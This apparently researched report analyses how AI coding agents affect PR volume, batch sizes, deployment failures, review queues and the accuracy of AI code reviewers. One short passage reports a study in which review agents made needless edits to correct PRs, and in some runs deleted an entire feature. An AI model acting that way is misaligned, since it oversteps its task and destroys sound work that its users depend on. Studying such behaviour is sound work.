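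A much larger study, by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, found smaller increases. They used Jellyfish's data on more than 700,000 employees at over 700 companies, from 2021 to March 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Agenti AI di programmazione, Harvard* explains that they compared companies before and after adoption, making use of differences in when companies adopted. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that introducing agents raised lines of code by 30%, commits by 20% and PRs by 23%. The rate at which companies completed tasks and epics did not change significantly, nor did the size or complexity of the tasks.

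This last finding conflicts with the 66% rise in epics Faros reports. Chen and Stratton have the stronger design, because an industry-wide rise in completed epics would inflate Faros's before-and-after figure but largely cancel out in theirs. They also checked whether tasks had changed in size, since teams could complete more tasks by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. But their result covers only the first period after agents arrived, and companies may take longer to turn more code into more features.

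*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for hosting code, and matched each with a similar developer from a year earlier. After adopting agents that work alongside them, developers produced 741% more lines of code and 65% more PRs, but only 20% more releases (published versions of their software). When they also used agents that work on their own, PRs rose to about 2.5 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times. The researchers' explanation is that people still have to review, combine and release the code, and each of these steps keeps only part of the gain from the step before.

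CircleCI's data show a similar pattern for the median team, whose automated runs rose by 15% on feature branches but fell by 7% on the main branch, according to Thoughtworks.

### Where PRs grew and where they did not

Chen and Stratton's figures imply that the average PR grew by only about 6%, since lines rose by 30% and the number of PRs by 23% (1.30 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 1.06). Jellyfish found that AI-assisted PRs contain 18% more code on average. Both results can be right, because if a third of a company's PRs are AI-assisted and those are 18% larger than the rest, the company's average PR grows by 6%.

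Both are far below the 51% and 154% in the Faros reports. Part of the gap may arise because Faros compares each team's extreme quarters. Chen and Stratton measure what happened when agents arrived. Many of the companies will already have had simpler AI assistants by then, so some growth in PR size could be in their baseline. Comparing companies with each other would also remove any growth that occurred at all of them at once.

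The line count in the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues is a poor guide to how much code a reviewer at a company would have to read. With 741% more lines and 65% more PRs, each PR would contain about five times as much code. But the developers in this sample already changed an average of nearly 26,000 lines a week before they adopted an agent, while opening fewer than one PR. Nobody writes that much by hand, so the total probably includes generated files and copied libraries. Developers also made about nine commits for every PR they opened, so much of the code seems to have reached the main branch without a PR.

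Inside large companies, the evidence on size is mostly anecdotal. Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's Office of the CTO, describes working for days with AI on a major feature and ending up with an enormous PR. Epoch AI, a research group, studied the public repository for OpenAI's Codex coding agent, using language models to estimate how long each merged PR would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which a core contributor merged work had a total estimate of more than 24 hours, compared with 2% a year earlier. This increase in work per day could come from larger PRs or from more of them, and Epoch AI cautions that longer or more complex contributions are not necessarily more valuable.

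### The size of agent-written changes

Nearly all the growth in PR size in Faros's 2026 dataset comes from developers who used AI and then submitted the code themselves. Agents opened fewer than 1% of the PRs, under a strict definition that counts only those where no human started the process, so the dataset provides little evidence about PRs that agents submit by themselves.

Agents leave clearer traces in public code, often by signing their commits. *Agentic Much?* (2026) used these traces to study 128,018 GitHub projects and found that agent-assisted commits were larger than human-only commits. A large share of the agent-assisted commits added features or fixed bugs. Larger commits don't necessarily mean larger PRs, though, because one PR can contain many commits. A developer could split a change into several small commits, while an agent could submit the same change as one large commit.

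*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reviews research on PR size and finds that AI-written PRs are larger than human ones in some studies, but smaller and more focused in others. Many of these studies use the same dataset, AIDev, which contains 932,791 agent-written PRs. Whether AI-written PRs turn out larger or smaller depends on which agents and repositories a study includes and where it sets its thresholds. For instance, if researchers keep small hobby projects, their sample may include PRs in which an agent built a whole application. Restricting the sample to popular projects could leave mostly narrow bug fixes, because maintainers there tend to reject sprawling changes.

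*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) criticises earlier work on AIDev for treating agents as one homogeneous group. An average across all agents can change when one becomes more popular, even if none of them works differently. AIDev is also going out of date quickly. It covers 2025, and GitHub reported that by June 2026 agents were opening more than 17 million PRs a month, about 18 times as many as AIDev contains. There is no good basis yet for saying that agents generally write larger PRs than people do.

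### One team's weekly lines to review

The disagreement about size matters for reviewers because the number of lines they have to read is the number of PRs multiplied by their average size. The table applies three of the published estimates to a hypothetical team that submits 40 PRs a week, averaging 100 changed lines each: Chen and Stratton's for companies that introduced agents, then those from the 2026 and 2025 Faros reports.

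| Rise applied | PRs a week | Lines per PR | Lines to review a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before) | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| PRs +23%, total lines +30% | 49 | 106 | 5,200 |
| PRs +16.2%, size +51.3% | 46 | 151 | about 7,000 |
| PRs +98%, size +154% | 79 | 254 | about 20,100 |

In the third row, neither increase looks large, but together they give reviewers 76% more lines to read. If four people share the reviews equally, each goes from 1,000 lines a week to about 1,300, 1,750 or 5,000, depending on the estimate. On a real team, the extra lines won't come equally from each developer. Gergely reports in *The Pulse* that the median user of the AI code editor Cursor generates about 700 lines a week with it, and a user at the 90th percentile nearly 9,000. On a team of ten, one user at the 90th percentile would generate more code than nine median users combined.

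## How batch size affects deployment failures

When a team merges more changes but deploys no more often, each deployment contains more changes. The chance that a deployment fails then rises, even if each change is as safe as before. This arithmetic can explain part of a measured fall in delivery stability, separate from the real harm that large batches do.

### The failure rate of a shared deployment

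Suppose each change has a probability p of making its deployment fail, and that a fault in one change makes a fault in another neither more nor less likely. A single change is sound with probability 1 − p. A deployment of n changes succeeds only if all n are sound, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that it fails is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Medical laboratories that pool samples use the same formula. *A comparison of group testing architectures for COVID-19 testing* (2020) uses it to calculate the chance that a pool contains a sample from at least one infected person.

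If p is 2%, a deployment with one change fails 2% of the time. A deployment with ten changes has a 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, chance of succeeding, so it fails about 18% of the time. The table compares the results of shipping the same 100 changes in batches of different sizes.

| Changes per deployment | Deployments | Change fail rate | Expected failed deployments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2.0% | 2.0 |
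| 5 | 20 | 9.6% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 18.3% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 63.6% | 1.3 |

Deploying changes in batches of ten instead of one at a time multiplies the change fail rate by nine, while the expected number of failed deployments falls from 2 to about 1.8. On average, 2 of the 100 changes are faulty in every row. The number of failed deployments falls slightly only because two faulty changes sometimes land in the same deployment, which counts as one failure.

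The rework rate, the other half of DORA's stability factor, also rises with batch size. If each failed deployment leads to one unplanned repair deployment, 100 single-change deployments lead to 2 repairs, or about 2% of all deployments. Ten deployments of ten changes lead to 1.8 repairs, or about 15% of all deployments. A team that released the same code less often would therefore look far less stable on both measures.

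AI tools are more likely to add changes than to regroup a fixed number of them. On a fixed release schedule, the added changes can make each batch larger even if PRs stay the same size. Suppose the online shop deploys ten changes once a week, and AI raises that to thirteen, roughly the growth per deployment that the 2026 Faros figures imply. The chance of a failed deployment rises from 18% to 23% a week. If the shop instead deploys 30% more often and keeps to ten changes at a time, its change fail rate stays at 18%, but it can expect 0.24 failures a week, compared with 0.23 on the weekly schedule. Customers would hardly notice the difference, although the change fail rate rises only on the weekly schedule.

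Real changes are not fully independent. A developer may build five changes on the same misreading of a requirement, and if these ship together, they cause one failed deployment instead of five. This clustering makes large batches fail less often than the formula predicts.

Deployments can also fail for reasons unrelated to the changes, such as a mistyped server address. If this happens in 1% of deployments, 100 single-change deployments cause about 3 failures in total, while ten batches of ten cause only about 1.9. That was once a good reason to deploy rarely. In the foreword to DORA's 2025 report, Kim recalls deployments with hundreds of error-prone manual steps, which companies dared to do only once a year. Deploying changes one at a time makes sense once a team has automated most of those steps.

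### Faults that appear only in combination

Two changes that each work alone can fail when combined, and the formula doesn't account for this. A batch of n changes contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Ten changes make 45 pairs and twenty make 190, so doubling the batch roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could conflict.

*RefFilter* (2025) defines a semantic conflict as a case in which independently correct changes cause unintended behaviour once combined. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests* (2023) gives an example in which a program tidies the spaces in a text twice, because two developers each added a call to the same function. Two developers then notice the redundancy and each delete a different call. Each version works by itself, but the merged version has no call left and doesn't tidy the text. The paper warns that most semantic conflicts might reach users undetected.

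In data from Uber that predate today's AI coding tools, the risk of conflict between code changes grew with the number pending at once. *Keeping Master Green at Scale* (Ananthanarayanan, Saeida Ardekani and colleagues, 2019) covers nine months of changes to the shared code for the company's Android and iOS apps. When two pending changes touched the same logical part of the code, the newer one had a 5% chance of working alone but breaking the main branch when combined with the other. With sixteen such changes, the newest had a 40% chance of conflicting with the rest.

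This is a steep rise, though less steep than the number of pairs might suggest. The newest of sixteen changes can conflict with any of the other fifteen, and if each conflict had an independent 5% chance, the chance of at least one would be 54%. Many pairs in an ordinary deployment also touch unrelated code, so they are unlikely to conflict. The conflicts at Uber broke the build or its tests, so engineers could catch them before production.

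Splitting a batch does not remove a conflict either. If the shop deploys one of two clashing changes on Monday and the other on Tuesday, the fault appears on Tuesday, but the author of Tuesday's change can test it beforehand against a version that contains Monday's. How long changes are developed separately before they are merged may therefore matter more than how many are deployed together. At Uber, a change that started from a version of the main branch between one and ten hours old had a 10% to 20% chance of breaking the main branch.

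### Larger changes and weaker review

Batch size also means the number of lines in a single change, which researchers linked to defects long before AI wrote code. *Influence of Technical and Social Factors for Introducing Bugs* (2018) cites earlier work in which buggy commits touched roughly three times as many files as other commits. *Using Source Code Density to Improve the Accuracy of Automatic Commit Classification* (2020) cites another study that found change size to be a significant predictor of faults.

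These older results don't show that large changes are riskier per line. If every line carries the same small risk, a commit three times as long is about three times as likely to contain a bug, and splitting it into three would leave the total number of bugs unchanged. Size does additional harm only if a line in a large change is riskier than a line in a small one. Weaker review of large changes could plausibly cause this.

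*Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 PRs with at least two files from 182 GitHub projects. Each additional file in a PR reduced the odds that any given file received a review comment by about 8.7%. The effect compounds, so a file in a PR of twelve files has about 60% lower odds of a comment than a file in a PR of two. The paper also cites an earlier experiment with 106 participants, in which reviewers were 64% more likely to detect a bug in the first file listed than in the last.

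A comment is only a rough sign of attention, since a reviewer can read a file carefully and have nothing to add. The study's results on bugs also show a less clear pattern than its results on comments. Rahman and colleagues counted a file as having a hidden bug if the next PR to modify it did so in a bug-fixing commit. By this measure, more than 60% of files in PRs of two or three files were buggy, compared with 35% in PRs of ten files and more than 59% in PRs of over twenty files.

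Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small PRs may give reviewers too little context. Many small PRs may also be hasty repairs to troubled code that soon needs repairing again. The association with size was weak. More than half of the files in the analysis counted as buggy, so the measure must include many faults too minor to cause a deployment failure. The researchers do not recommend ten files as a target, and advise developers who split a change to keep enough context in each part.

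*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) surveys clearer evidence against large changes. Reviewers find fewer defects in them and write less useful comments, and the changes need more revisions. The survey also cites a ceiling of 200 lines an hour for careful review. At that speed, a 1,000-line change takes five hours, and many reviewers may stop reading closely well before then.

Large changes also take longer to merge, and an AI reviewer doesn't remove that delay. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, a 2026 study of reviews by GitHub's Copilot, pull requests (PRs) without a Copilot review merged at a 9.6% lower rate for each 2.7-fold increase in added lines. Copilot reviews were associated with faster merging for PRs of average size, but this advantage shrank as PRs grew.

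### Finding and undoing the fault

When a deployment of one change fails, that change is the obvious place to look. If the deployment contains ten changes, any of them could be the cause, and engineers often search by bisection. They test the version halfway through the batch, keep the half that contains the fault and repeat. Each doubling of the batch adds one test, so ten changes need up to four tests and fifty need up to six.

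Even a few tests can take a long time. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) reports that a single bisection step for the database system SAP HANA could take several hours, because the CI system had to compile, install and test the software again. Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, developers merged hundreds of changes within minutes. Each change had passed its own tests, but together they slowed the app down considerably. Engineers spent several hours bisecting, and new changes made the problem worse until the company had to block the main branch.

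Batching can still be worthwhile for tests. *Accelerating Continuous Integration with Parallel Batch Testing* (2023) notes that if 50 changes need the same tests, running them once for the whole batch saves 49 runs if the batch passes. Mozilla groups anywhere from a handful to several dozen commits for Firefox's performance tests. In *Risk-Aware Batch Testing for Performance Regression Detection*, Sayedsalehi, Rigby and Mierzwinski (2026) simulated a schedule that prioritises commits that a model rates as risky. It needed 32.4% fewer test runs than a baseline modelled on Mozilla's practice and cut the longest wait to identify the commit behind a regression by 26.2%, while the average wait stayed about the same. Mozilla batches commits only for testing, though, where a slow search uses machine time and keeps engineers waiting. In production, users may have to live with the fault until the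 search ends.

If a team rolls back first to spare its users, it withdraws sound changes along with the faulty one. In the example with 100 changes and a 2% risk for each, deployments of ten fail 1.8 times on average, so rollbacks withdraw about 18 changes, of which 16 are sound. If the team ships each change separately, it withdraws only the faulty ones, 2 on average. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe the same problem at an earlier step in Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. As of 2019, its test queue rejected the whole batch after a failure, and the sound changes had to go through another round.

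Weaker review and clashes between changes could explain why heavier AI use goes with a higher instability score, because both let more faults reach production. Slow searches for the fault and large rollbacks make each failure harder to recover from but not more frequent, so they can't explain the higher score.

### Small batches in the 2025 survey

DORA's 2025 survey measured both batch size and AI adoption. Its batch score combines three answers: the approximate number of lines in the latest change to the respondent's main application, the number of changes the team typically puts into one release, and the time a developer needs to complete a single task. Lower numbers give a team a higher score for working in small batches.

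The researchers also examined whether AI's association with other outcomes depends on this score. In teams with smaller batches, AI adoption was associated with a larger gain in product performance and with less friction at work, although it had no association with friction across the whole survey. DORA reports both results with a high degree of certainty. The gain in individual effectiveness (how effective people feel) was slightly smaller in these teams.

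DORA considers the overall result favourable to small batches. Its theory is that AI makes people feel effective mainly by helping them generate a lot of code quickly. Small batches limit this, so DORA takes the smaller gain in effectiveness among teams that use them as support for the theory. This is reasonable, but people in those teams may also have felt effective before they used AI and had less to gain.

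These results may look stronger than they are. DORA began with 15 candidate capabilities and kept the seven that showed substantial evidence of an interaction with AI. When researchers examine many combinations of capabilities and outcomes, a few can look convincing by chance, and selecting those tends to exaggerate the size of the effects.

The chapter reports no interaction between AI adoption and small batches for delivery instability. Its summary diagram links the capabilities to seven outcomes, including throughput, code quality and friction, but not to delivery instability. DORA does not say whether it tested for such an interaction. The survey therefore provides no direct evidence that small batches weaken the association between AI and unstable delivery.

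Google has since made a stronger claim, with Boonstra writing that working in small batches ensures that speed "translates to product performance rather than instability". The interactions in the 2025 survey support the claim about product performance, as far as a survey can, but no published result supports the claim about instability.

### What the results imply for the 2024 hypothesis

DORA's 2024 hypothesis is that AI leads to larger batches, which raise the change fail rate. The formula and the older research make the second step easy to believe. Even modest growth in batch size could have a noticeable effect, because at low failure rates the change fail rate rises almost in proportion to the number of changes per deployment. The evidence that AI leads to larger batches is weaker, since estimates of PR growth vary widely and little telemetry records how many changes each deployment contains.

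The 2025 interactions don't fill this gap, because they compare teams with small batches to teams with large ones, regardless of why the batches are large. A team whose changes doubled in size after it adopted AI can get the same score as a team that has made large changes for twenty years. Even an interaction for instability would have shown only that AI's association with failures depends on batch size, not that AI had made batches larger.

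DORA's 2025 data cover both batch size and AI adoption, so they could allow the direct test that was missing in 2024, but the chapter does not report one. It would help to analyse the three answers separately in such a test. With AI, a developer might write 600 lines in an afternoon instead of 200 lines in two days. The answer about lines would then indicate a larger batch and the answer about task length a smaller one, so the combined score might barely change.

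In 2025, DORA made its hypothesis more specific, suggesting that AI use is associated with instability partly because larger batches are harder to review. This explanation can be distinguished from the arithmetic effect of batch size. If teams merely put the same faults into fewer deployments, their change fail rate will rise, but the number of failed deployments per 100 changes will stay level or fall slightly. If reviewers miss more faults in large changes, failures per 100 changes of similar content should rise too. DORA's survey measures only the share of deployments that failed or were unplanned repairs, so distinguishing the two explanations would require telemetry that counts both changes and failures.

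## Whether code review keeps pace

If AI adoption leads to more and larger PRs, a team usually has to review the extra code with the same reviewers as before. In telemetry data, heavier AI use is associated with much longer reviews, but in DORA's 2024 survey, people who relied more on AI reported slightly faster reviews.

### Review as a queue

PRs that await review form a queue, and queueing theory gives a rough idea of how long they take. Suppose a team has one pool of reviewers who can handle 10 PRs a day, and PRs arrive at random times. The mean time from opening a PR to the end of its review is

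mean time in days = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

with capacity and arrivals both in PRs per day. At 8 arrivals a day, a PR takes half a day on average. At 9.5 it takes two days, so 19% more PRs make each one take four times as long.

The time rises so steeply because reviewers can't use spare hours on PRs that haven't arrived yet. If five PRs arrive on Monday and fourteen on Tuesday, the reviewers finish early on Monday but still have all fourteen to review on Tuesday. A team close to its capacity has few quiet days to clear the backlog from busy ones.

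By Little's Law, the average number of open PRs equals the average rate at which PRs are opened multiplied by the average time each stays open.

| PRs arriving per day | Mean time to finish review | PRs open at once, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 11 | No stable average | Grows by about 1 a day |

Larger PRs reduce review capacity. If PRs grow by 20% and reviewers read at the same pace, the team can handle only about 8.3 a day. With 8 PRs still arriving each day, the mean time for a PR to get through review rises from half a day to three days.

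The model represents the pool of reviewers as one fast reviewer who takes PRs in order, with review times that vary randomly around a fixed average. Real queues can be longer if, for example, only two people understand the payment code, or shorter if reviewers work late or authors use some of the time AI saves them to review PRs. Little's Law holds without these assumptions, as long as the queue doesn't keep growing.

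When PRs arrive faster than a team can review them, they may wait longer, reviewers may read each one less closely, or the team may merge some without review. Shallower and skipped reviews both shorten the queue, so a stable review time doesn't prove that reviewers are keeping up.

### Longer waits

In Faros's 2025 data, reviews took 91% longer when teams used AI most than when they used it least. In Faros's 2026 data, the median wait for a first review rose by 156.6%, the mean time in review by 199.6%, and the median time in review by 441.5%.

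Faros doesn't give the hours behind these percentages. An increase in the median from 30 minutes to 2.7 hours would be the same in percentage terms as one from one day to more than five, but it would delay a release far less. The review times come from task trackers such as Jira, so they depend on when someone updates the task. Developers who handle more tasks may update them late, which would lengthen the recorded times without lengthening the reviews.

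Faros argues that larger, more complex PRs cannot explain such an increase by themselves, and that much of the code must be arriving unready for review. The queue model makes this inference doubtful. In the model, a team that can review 10 PRs a day but receives only 4 takes an average of 0.17 days per PR. If it then receives 16.2% more PRs, each 51.3% larger, as in Faros's data, arrivals rise to 4.6 a day, capacity falls to 6.6, and the mean time triples to 0.51 days. This matches the rise in Faros's mean, although a different starting point would give a different result. Longer reviews therefore don't show that the code is worse, though it may well be.

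LinearB, which also sells engineering analytics, compared PRs by how much AI was used to create them. Its *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) covers 8.1 million PRs from 4,800 teams. The table gives 75th percentiles, the values that three quarters of PRs fall below.

| Kind of PR | Lines changed | Wait for a reviewer | Start of review to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written without substantial AI use | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |
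| AI-assisted, submitted by a developer | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Created and submitted by an AI agent | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |

The web page for LinearB's *Annual report* (2026) advertises different numbers, with AI PRs waiting 4.6 times as long for review and then getting through it twice as fast. The full report doesn't support the twice-as-fast figure for either kind of AI PR.

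These waits are weaker evidence of overload than they look. If overloaded reviewers took PRs in order, every PR would wait longer. Here reviewers start on unassisted PRs within hours and leave agents' PRs until the next day, so they are choosing what to read. LinearB suggests some reasons: companies often give agents low-priority work, and an agent's PR may have no human owner to push for approval. Within 30 days, 32.7% of AI PRs merged, compared with 84.4% of manual ones. But AI-assisted PRs have a human owner and still waited about two and a half times as long as unassisted ones. They were also 2.6 times as large, which may have led busy reviewers to put them off.

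Surveys and comments suggest that AI-generated changes slow code review, but give little idea of how large the problem is. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers *The State of CI/CD in 2026*, a survey of software teams by JetBrains, which makes programming tools. Teams using AI said the volume of generated changes slows their reviews, but the article gives no figure for how many said so. In Harness' *State of AI-Driven Software Releases* (2026), 29% of 500 engineering leaders said they were spending more time on code review than before, so most did not report an increase.

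*Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, describes an analysis of 1,110 written comments from Google engineers in the third quarter of 2025. When AI helped an author produce a pull request faster, it often created extra mental work for the reviewer, who still had to check every line. The researchers grouped the comments by theme and did not measure hours, so the analysis shows how the burden moves between colleagues but not how large it is.

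### Shallower reviews

AI-assisted PRs in LinearB's data were much larger than unassisted ones but took 23% less time from the start of review to merging. Dividing the 75th-percentile size by the 75th-percentile time gives about 126 changed lines per hour for AI-assisted PRs and 37 for unassisted ones. These figures don't measure reading speed, because the time includes reviewers' breaks and the two percentiles may describe different PRs. AI-assisted PRs also changed less existing code, and a reviewer may need less time for new code that nothing else depends on yet.

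Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that reviewers are reading less closely. LinearB thinks they may be scanning for major problems instead of examining the whole change, and one engineering leader in its survey complained that more code was reaching production through "rubber stamping".

The comment counts in Faros's 2026 data also suggest less thorough review, though Faros interprets them as showing that the code needs more scrutiny. Comments per PR rose by 25%, while PR size rose by 51.3%. If the two averages describe similar teams, each changed line received about 17% fewer comments (1.25 ÷ 1.513 ≈ 0.83). AI agents wrote some of those comments, so the number of human comments per changed line must have fallen further. Overload isn't necessarily the reason, since Rahman and colleagues found that files in larger PRs were less likely to receive comments in a study that was not about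 teams under pressure from AI.

### Merging without review

Faros's figure of 31.3% for PRs merged without review is an increase. Faros lists it among the percentage changes from low to high AI adoption and states in its summary that 31% more PRs are merging without any review. Some secondary accounts, including Osmani (2026) in *Agentic Code Review*, also treat it as an increase, but others treat it as the share of all PRs merged without review, which Faros doesn't publish.

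It is less clear whether the 31.3% rise was in the number of PRs merged without review or in their share of all merged PRs. If it was the number, part of the rise comes from growth in PRs overall, since merged PRs per developer rose by 16.2%. A team that used to merge 10% of its PRs without review would then merge about 11.3% that way. If it was the share, the same team would now merge 13.1% without review.

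Faros counts a PR as unreviewed only if neither a person nor an AI agent reviewed it. Agents reviewed a quarter of the PRs in the 2026 dataset and none in the 2025 one, so the number that no person reviewed may have risen by more than the reported 31.3%.

Osmani argues that nobody decided to stop reviewing and that reviewers could not keep up with the volume. That is plausible, but some teams may have stopped deliberately. Osmani's own essay describes a former Meta engineer who works alone, ships about 40 PRs a day and has largely stopped reading the code, relying on detailed plans and an automated check before each merge. A company might also exempt documentation or routine updates from review. Faros is worried that unreviewed code now enters production more often, but the effect on stability depends on which PRs teams leave unreviewed.

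### Why DORA found faster reviews

In DORA's 2024 survey, code reviews were about 3% faster for a 25% rise in AI adoption, but Faros found that reviews slowed by many times that amount.

Timing is probably part of the explanation. DORA ran its survey in early 2024. Faros wrote in mid-2025 that most companies had reached widespread use (more than 60% of developers using AI each week) only in the previous two or three quarters. So most of DORA's respondents answered before the heavy use that Faros linked to long reviews. Early tools may have helped reviewers understand unfamiliar code without adding much code to review.

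The survey also measured review time coarsely. DORA's *Survey Questions*, published for its generative AI report, lists six answers for how long a review takes: under an hour, under a day, up to a week, up to a month, up to six months, and longer. If a respondent's typical review time rose from 2 hours to nearly 11, the increase would match that of Faros's median, yet the respondent would still choose "less than one day". Wide bands can hide a slowdown, but they don't explain why heavier AI users reported faster reviews.

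Comparing individuals could hide a slowdown too. If one developer opens twice as many PRs with AI, the whole team waits longer for reviews, including colleagues who never use it. They would all report slow reviews, and the survey would show little difference between heavy and light AI users.

Lighter review could explain the reported gain, as DORA acknowledged. LinearB's AI-assisted PRs fit this explanation, since they waited longer for a reviewer but then took less time to merge. The smaller gain in approval speed also fits, because DORA measured approval from when someone proposed a change, which includes any wait. But approval can involve steps other than code review, so the smaller gain might have another cause.

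The two findings mostly don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and can both be true of their own time. Lighter review is harder to confirm, because DORA did not ask how closely people read the code.

### How many defects AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a pull request and comments on possible faults. Researchers can test the reviewer by giving it old pull requests known to have introduced bugs and checking whether it finds those bugs.

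*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) evaluates AI code reviewers on 1,000 tests built from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the code was merged, and people found the other half later. The best AI reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs within its top five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7% overall.

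The newer model's reviews were also much longer, with about six comments and more than 1,000 words per PR, compared with about two comments from the older model. If a developer read only the first comment, the share of bugs found would rise from 36% to 42%. Much of the improvement therefore depends on developers reading past the first comment.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure, with the best systems finding about a third of known defects. The study tested older models on 174 PRs from open-source Python projects, and all the defects came from problems that users or developers reported later. Both this study and the one by Yang and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, which found about 34% of the defects that had escaped review in each. Better models and the inclusion of bugs that human reviewers had caught explain much of Yang and colleagues' higher overall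 score.

AI reviewers do worst on large changes and on bugs that depend on code outside the change, which is where human reviewers most need help. In the same study, the odds of finding a bug fell by about 41% for each standard-deviation increase in the logarithm of the change's size. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 further tests from two large private codebases at one company. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source tests. A reviewer at the online shop might notice a wrong percentage in the discount code, but would need to know the rest of the system to see that another service rounds prices differently.

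Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This shows that an agent can find many bugs that human reviewers miss. But the figure doesn't predict what share a real team would catch, because they built the benchmark so that human reviewers made exactly half the catches.

### False alarms

Detection rates need a measure of false alarms beside them, because a reviewer that comments on every line will find most bugs but be useless. Pereira and colleagues had AI judges rate a comment as useful if it pointed to the known defect or made another constructive suggestion. The judges rated 78% of comments from Google's Gemini Code Assist as useful, but the tool found only 8.1% of the known defects.

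Reported accuracy varies widely among AI review tools. Osmani cites an early 2026 benchmark in which about 49% of the comments from CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, were correct. Anthropic's engineers marked under 1% of the findings from the company's own review tool as incorrect. The two figures measure different things. A benchmark that compares comments with a fixed list of bugs can count a valid comment as wrong because the bug isn't on the list, and a busy engineer may ignore a wrong comment without marking it.

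Osmani also describes a trial of four AI reviewers on 146 PRs, in which 93.4% of the flagged code locations were flagged by only one tool. Osmani takes this as a reason to run two different tools. It could be, if the additional findings are real bugs, but two tools would also usually raise different false alarms.

*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) had agents review and fix five PRs that were already correct, with 25 runs for each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 made unnecessary edits in 64% of runs and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Fable 5.1 made such edits in 80% and deleted the entire new feature in the other 20%. Telling an agent to fix something encourages it to find a fault, and five PRs are a small sample. But when a separate checker first reported no problems, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs.

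Unhelpful review comments take time to read even when nobody acts on them. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury and Ferdous, 2026) cites earlier work in which developers addressed 60% of comments from human reviewers but only 0.9% to 19.2% of those from AI reviewers, depending on the tool. Among the AI-written PRs in the paper's own data, 45.2% of those reviewed only by automated tools were merged, compared with 68.4% of those reviewed only by people.

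They link the lower merge rate to noisy comments, because in 60% of the abandoned PRs with only automated review, at most 30% of the comments raised an important problem. But they did not examine the comments on merged PRs, which may have been just as noisy. People may also leave a PR to the tools because they have no interest in merging it. And the category includes conventional security scanners, so its results are only limited evidence about AI.

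### Whether AI reviewers save human time

An AI reviewer adds to people's work if they must read its comments and still review the PR themselves. In a controlled study that Yang and colleagues cite, expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor problems, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. Yang and colleagues also cite a study of 4,335 PRs at one company, where developers acted on many automated comments but PRs took longer to close. Neither study used the best models of 2026. A newer model that catches more serious bugs might do better, though its longer reviews would also take longer to read.

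When a team is near its review capacity, a small change in the human work per PR has a large effect on how long PRs take. For the team that can review 10 PRs a day and receives 9.5, each PR takes two days on average. If AI review cuts the human work on each PR by 10%, the average falls to about 0.6 days. If reading the AI's comments adds 3% to the work instead, the average rises to nearly five days.

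Baolin and Harvey recommend giving AI feedback to the author while they are still writing the code, instead of to the reviewer. The author knows what the code should do and can dismiss false alarms quickly, and the reviewer receives a PR with fewer faults. This seems more likely to save reviewers time than adding more comments to the finished PR, but Baolin and Harvey did not test it.

AI can also increase the amount of review without saving anyone time. According to Osmani, Anthropic's tool raised the share of the company's PRs that received a substantive review from 16% to 54%. Many of the additional reviews presumably went to PRs that would previously have got only a quick glance.

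Review time would fall most if AI replaced human review for some PRs. Faros suggests this for low-risk parts of the code, with people still reading changes to security and customer-facing services. If the busy team did this for a quarter of its PRs, arrivals for human review would fall from 9.5 to 7.1 a day, and their mean time in review would fall from two days to about a third of a day. But 57% of the leaders in Harness's survey said that people still review every line of AI-generated code. They have some reason for caution, since Yang and colleagues found that human reviewers were much better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, though agents were better at finding severe bugs.

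## Whether automated testing and staging keep pace

Human reviewers tire as change volume rises, but a company can rent more machines to run automated tests. Even if the tests run faster, more defects will reach production as change volume rises if checks catch the same share of them as before.

### The catch rate a team needs

Suppose the online shop's developers write 100 changes a week, 10 of them defective, and the team's checks (review, CI and staging together) catch 90% of the defective ones. One defect a week then escapes to production. In general,

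escaped defects = changes × defective share × (1 − catch rate)

The table shows what happens if AI doubles the number of changes, and what happens if the defective share rises as well.

| Changes a week | Defective share | Defective changes | Escapes if checks catch 90% | Catch rate that keeps escapes at one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 2 | 95% |
| 200 | 15% | 30 | 3 | about 97% |

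To go from catching 90% of defects to catching 97%, the team would have to cut the share it misses by more than two-thirds, from 10% to 3%. The defects its checks miss today are also likely to be the hardest to catch.

If the team deploys each change separately and only wants to hold its change fail rate steady, it can let two defects escape from 200 changes. It then still needs to catch only 90% of defects, or a little over 93% if 15% of the changes are defective, but its customers encounter twice as many faults.

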